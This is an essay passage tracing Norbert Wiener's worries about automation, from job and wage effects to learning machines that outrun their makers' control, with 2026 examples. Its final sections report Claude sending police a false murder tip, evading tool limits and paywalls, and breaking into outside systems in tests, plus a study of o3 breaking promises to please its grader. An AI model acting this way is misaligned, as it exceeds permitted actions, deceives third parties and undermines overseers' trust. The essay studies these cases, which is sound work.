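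Chapter IX supports McCarthy. Wiener called the problem of giving machines sense organs "already effectively solved", referring to thermometers, photoelectric cells and similar instruments. For a car frame, he suggested spots of paint that would guide a photocell toward smooth metal lugs the tool could press against, and he added that any competent engineer could think of a dozen other ways. But this approach requires preparing the work beforehand so that the machine has almost nothing to recognize, while a person can pick parts out of a bin without such help. Wiener did see that engineers would have to invent some devices to match the hand and eye, and he exempted varied work outside the factory, but he seems to have underestimated how much factory work was also varied.

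McCarthy also complains that Wiener worried about unemployment but had few concrete proposals. This is a fair description of chapter IX, which ends by trusting in the good will of managers, but it is less fair to Wiener himself, who had offered to help Reuther's union either build the machines or suppress them. Those proposals were concrete enough, though neither had much chance of working.

### Skills and control

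Noble's *Forces of Production*, a study of machinists who lost the use of their skills, gives Heims evidence of a different kind of harm. Under numerical control, the method that was adopted, a programmer in an office worked out the tool's path from a drawing and put it on tape, and the machinist loaded the tape and watched. Record-playback, the rejected method, would have left the programming to the machinist.

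A machinist in this position is employed both before and after the change, so unemployment figures don't measure what he lost. Wiener came close to seeing this loss. In "The Machine Age" he wrote that taping was "the job for an intelligent man rather than for a deft man", and in chapter IX he assigned it to a specialized professional. He had separated the thinking from the handwork, but he wrote about the workers who would have to leave the factory and hardly at all about those who would stay. Noble's evidence comes from one industry and can't represent the whole economy. It supports Heims's view that we should ask who benefits from a machine, because managers chose the method that gave them control.

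### The evidence from 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Manufacturing had added 117,000 jobs since the previous December. These conditions are nothing like those of the 1930s. But unemployment fell because the labor force shrank by about a million over the year, while the number of people with jobs fell by only about 120,000. Retirement and lower immigration could both have contributed to these changes, and the Bureau attributes none of them to AI.

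Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The figures come from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US. The study reports that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected, and the researchers say this is because employers are failing to hire workers, rather than laying them off. The share of entry-level job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, but almost unchanged in the broader economy.

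The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the 1.5 million is an estimate. It is the difference between the actual 31.9 million jobs and the 33.4 million there would have been if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued, which was not certain. Attributing the gap to AI is a further inference, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. RAISE US also has a stake in the question. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that it started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The postings are better evidence for an effect of AI because they allow a comparison between industries that use it heavily and the whole economy, though industries differ in other ways too.

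Wiener's argument was about wages before it was about jobs, and there is some evidence on wages too. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude, to decide which were most exposed. After 2023, real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7 percent relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter, while the highest earners showed no significant effect. This is roughly what a limit on wages would look like before anyone lost a job. But the comparison works only if pay in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and low-paid workers got unusually large raises just after the pandemic, an effect that may since have worn off. Edlich and Slok also work for an asset manager,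 Apollo, rather than a research institute.

The machines have improved much faster than any of these employment figures have changed. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. The figure was 15.8 percent by the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

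These projects resemble the work that Wiener exempted. Each is different and in his day would have needed its own taping, but an agent works from a written description of what the client wants. Varied work has therefore lost much of the protection he thought it had, at least when people do it on a computer. However, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession from end to end. Somebody still has to find out what the client wants and respond when the client's wishes change.

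Whether people have time to adjust depends on how fast automation comes, as it did in Wiener's forecast. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments from experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that AI's abilities mostly rise steadily across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. That counts against an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for labor, but employers may adopt machines less gradually than the machines improve. In the example of the five operators, who cost $15,000 a year, the owner has no reason to replace them while the control system costs $16,000 a year, but he has a reason to replace them all once it costs $14,000, however slowly the price has fallen.

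## How did Wiener think a machine could escape its makers' purposes?

An automatic factory that puts people out of work still does what its owner wants, but Wiener also worried about machines that would not do what their owners wanted. His explanation of how this could happen changed during the 1950s. At first he mostly feared the people who would own the machines. By 1960 a checkers program had learned to beat its own programmer, and he thought a machine could do great harm that nobody had intended.

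### The chess machine and the governing machine

Chapter X of the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* discusses a chess-playing machine. Because no computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game, Wiener and Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, had each proposed a machine that would look a few moves ahead, score the positions it could reach and choose accordingly. It would play passable chess. Shannon also suggested that such a machine might be a step toward one that evaluated military situations, and Wiener took the suggestion seriously.

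Reviewing *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle had gone further and imagined a governing machine that would collect data on production and markets, estimate how people would react on average, and calculate the most probable course of events. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every contest with its citizens. Dubarle feared that it might make the mass of people statistically happy through deliberate injustice.

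Wiener replied that the machine was much too crude to take control of humanity by itself. But a small group could use it to control everyone else, he said, or politicians could govern by methods as indifferent to people as if a machine had designed them. The danger, he wrote, was "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". The psychologist Steven Pinker, who rejects forecasts of AI catastrophe, admires this part of Wiener's thinking.

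Wiener blamed part of the danger on Americans' habit of admiring know-how, the ability to accomplish a purpose, while neglecting "know-what", the ability to decide what the purpose should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared only about the mechanism, not the music. He had ended the 1950 edition by applying the distinction to the Cold War, complaining that American leaders copied their opponents' methods without any guiding principles of their own.

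Wiener had already begun his later argument in Chapter X, in the early 1950s. He warned that a machine able to learn would not necessarily make the decisions people would have made, or decisions they could accept. But he gave this problem only a few lines in a chapter mostly about human misuse.

### The shift by 1960

Wiener was still fairly calm in a 1952 paper on automatic machinery. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him as saying that machines had no "independent will and purpose" and threatened humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, attributed Wiener's calm partly to a belief that computers would always be far less complex than brains.

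Wiener took a different tone in a lecture at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on December 27, 1959. *Science* published an adapted version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, on May 6, 1960. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted that machines might come to rule mankind, and Wiener (1960) said that this catastrophe "comes nearer and nearer" as machines improve. He explained that Butler's machines had supplied only power, while the new ones also did some thinking and communicating.

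Wiener continued to blame people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand, but called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", because people dazzled by machines did not find out what the machines could and could not do. In 1960 he added to his warnings a mechanism by which even well-meaning owners could lose control.

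### A program that beat its programmer

Wiener used checkers as evidence against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, which he rejected entirely. People took this belief to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference.

The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, adds them up for each legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. A human opponent soon finds it rigid. A learning machine changes how it chooses actions based on past results. It sometimes stops playing to review earlier games, looks for the weights that best separate its wins from its losses and draws, and then resumes play with those weights.

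For example, suppose a program gives 10 points for each piece it is ahead and 1 point for each move open to it. Taking a piece would put it one ahead with 3 moves open, for 13 points. Another move would leave the pieces level with 9 moves open, for 9 points, so the program takes the piece. After reviewing its games, it changes the weights to 4 and 2. The first option is now worth 10 points and the second 18, so it leaves the piece alone. The programmer chose the two factors, but the new weights came from the games, and he might not have expected the new move.

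Wiener reported that such programs became markedly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and so escaped "the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He admitted that they were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. He also admitted that chess machines played only as well as a fair amateur.

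The checkers program was weaker than its fame suggested. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, its single win in a publicized 1962 match against Robert Nealey was historic, but people later exaggerated it and got the false impression that computers had solved checkers. This hardly weakens Wiener's argument, which requires only a program that makes good choices its author did not foresee. But "escaped control" is too strong. Samuel could not predict the program's next move, but he could switch the computer off at any time, and the program could only play checkers.

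### Why the power to stop a machine may not help

Wiener answered that people also have to know when to use the switch. He granted that every machine's behavior might be understandable eventually. But understanding it might take longer than the machine needed to finish its task, or even generations, so criticism could come too late to prevent the damage. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car hits the wall before he can brake.

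Learning makes the delay worse because the designer no longer follows many of the steps in the machine's decisions or knows what some of its moves are for. He may read every weight in the program and still be unable to predict what it will do next.

Human control of a machine is a form of feedback, so it fails if information about what the machine is doing does not come back in time. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia. A patient's muscles and motor nerves may be healthy, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense what position he is in or whether he is about to fall. Similarly, someone with an off switch cannot control a machine without a timely report of what it is doing.

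Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt because of a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but suppose the factory makes 400 more bottles a day than the owner can sell:

| When the owner finds out | Surplus bottles |
|---|---|
| After 7 days | 400 × 7 = 2,800 |
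| After 180 days | 400 × 180 = 72,000 |

The machine, its instructions and the switch are the same in both rows. Nothing in the factory has malfunctioned, because it is making as many bottles as possible.

Wiener used this case to illustrate machines that act faster than people can think, but it doesn't quite fit, because six months is plenty of time to understand that bottles are piling up. The problem is that nobody counts them, and a weekly stock report would fix that. A machine that does irreversible damage within a second is a harder case, because even a perfect report would come too late.

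### The purpose put into the machine

For that harder case, Wiener used the example of nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. Engineers would have to train them on war games, which have rules for scoring a victory. If those rules did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that counted as a victory but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

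Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves had ended up running the affairs of their duller Roman masters.

In "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man gets a talisman that grants three wishes, and asks for £200. A factory official then tells him that his son has died in the machinery and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. His second wish brings the son back as a ghost, and he uses the third to send it away. The talisman does what he asks, but he doesn't think to say that his son must not die for the money, because no human being would need to be told.

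Wiener expected the same trouble wherever two very different agents work together and one has not fully explained the purpose to the other. He concluded that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that we cannot get the data in time to interfere effectively once it has started, we must make certain before using it that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one "which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of it. People who can watch and correct a machine can start with a poor description of their purpose, but the description has to be more exact the less they can correct the machine.

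This is the sentence that people who work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want, usually quote. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it in *Human Compatible* (2019) to introduce his objection to machines that pursue a fixed objective, which may leave out something people value. He would rather have machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction. Wiener did not propose this, but it would help with the problem he raised, because an incomplete instruction is less dangerous when the machine accepts correction.

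### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose program was Wiener's best evidence, objected in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules.

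Samuel granted that a program might revise those rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. He thought no amount of this would give a machine a will. To believe otherwise, he said, one had to believe either in magic or that man's will is an illusion and his actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

Newspapers covered the reply favorably. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Samuel kept to this view, calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Almost twenty years later, he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified.

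Samuel is right about the slave analogy. A Greek philosopher in a Roman household had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and he dominated his master to satisfy them. Wiener gives no reason why greater skill at checkers or anything else would give a machine such wishes. A more intelligent bottle factory might be easier to manage, because it could detect falling sales and ask its owner whether to continue. Intelligence and obedience may conflict, but Wiener assumes this in his analogy without explaining why.

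The rest of Wiener's argument does not require a machine to have a will. The bottle factory has none, and the war machine could ruin a country while following its scoring rules perfectly. Samuel's own phrase "subsidiary intentions" leaves room for both cases, since a programmer may specify the rules by which a machine forms its intermediate aims without knowing what those aims will be. Samuel showed that the programmer is the source of the machine's behavior, which is a good reason to hold him responsible for it. Wiener claimed that the programmer may not foresee that behavior or stop it in time, and Samuel's program was an example of behavior its programmer did not foresee.

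### What Heims takes from the paper

Heims mentions the lecture only briefly in his introduction to Wiener's book. He says it "provoked" a gathering of scientists, and lists it among the works in which Wiener kept thinking about ethics after 1954. He also takes from it the phrase "the imaginative forward glance", which he uses for the duty to estimate an invention's effects before announcing it.

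Wiener used the phrase "an imaginative forward glance at history" a little differently. At the end of the paper, he says the individual scientist works within a process so long that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life. The scientist needs this forward glance to judge whether science still serves the ends he cares about. Wiener didn't mention holding back an invention until someone had made the estimate, but he did say that rushing to use new powers is not always for the better, and that we must use our whole imagination to examine where they may lead. Heims's rule is therefore a fair extension of the paper, though Heims presents it as Wiener's own advice.

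Heims also leaves out most of Wiener's argument. In his introduction, he doesn't mention the checkers program, the mismatch in speed or the purpose put into the machine. His question of who benefits suits the deskilled machinists and military command systems he goes on to discuss, where the machine does what its owners want and other people suffer for it. But asking who benefits would not have warned the owner of the bottle factory, because he is himself the victim.

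Wiener's main point about learning machines was that their designers can't foresee what they will do. Imagining a machine's consequences before its release is useful, especially when nobody will be able to intervene later, but it can't replace information about what the machine is doing once it runs.

### The false police tip

That information came late in a 2026 case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade its web tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

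Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a Philadelphia police form asking for tips about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

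The model sent the tip on July 18. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28. The company told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable. A spam filter had caught the tip, so no detective wasted time on it.

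Both of Wiener's conditions for trouble were present. The instructions didn't fully describe what Anthropic wanted, since any person would have understood that a false murder tip was unacceptable, and nobody saw the result in time to correct it. The case resembles Wiener's bottle factory rather than his war machine, because nobody was looking even though Anthropic could have stopped the test at any moment and a person could have read the tip in a few seconds.

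Checking what a machine has done can be hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company didn't find one January case until August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. A person reading one of those every minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years. Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine, but in this case people needed another copy of Claude to help them keep up.

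By the time Anthropic published the October report, it had turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. Wiener's conclusion leaves out this remedy of limiting what a machine can access when people can neither watch it closely enough nor be certain of its purpose.

### Models that please their grader

The way companies train AI models closely parallels the war game. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer wants the model to do the task well, but training uses only the score, so the model might learn to pursue a high score instead.

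This is hard to detect, because a model that seeks a good score and one that aims to do what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave the copies a coding task that a model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

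| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that cared about its developers' wishes should have moved the other way. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time in the condition where the leadership preferred honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their behavior changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers and no grader was involved.

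OpenAI did not release these models, and the researchers planted the beliefs themselves, so we can't infer from the percentages how often a finished product would break a promise. The trend during training is more worrying, because Højmark and colleagues used the same method on both versions, and the later one differed only in having more reinforcement learning.

Wiener expected people to write down the wrong rules for victory. Here, if the grader had rewarded honesty throughout, the late version would have looked honest, as it did in the 9 percent condition, but its honesty would still have depended on what it believed the grader wanted. Checking the purpose put into the machine would therefore not have been enough. Samuel could still say that the model has no will and that its aims come from a procedure chosen by its engineers, none of whom told it to put the grader ahead of the company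 and who needed an experiment to find out that it did.
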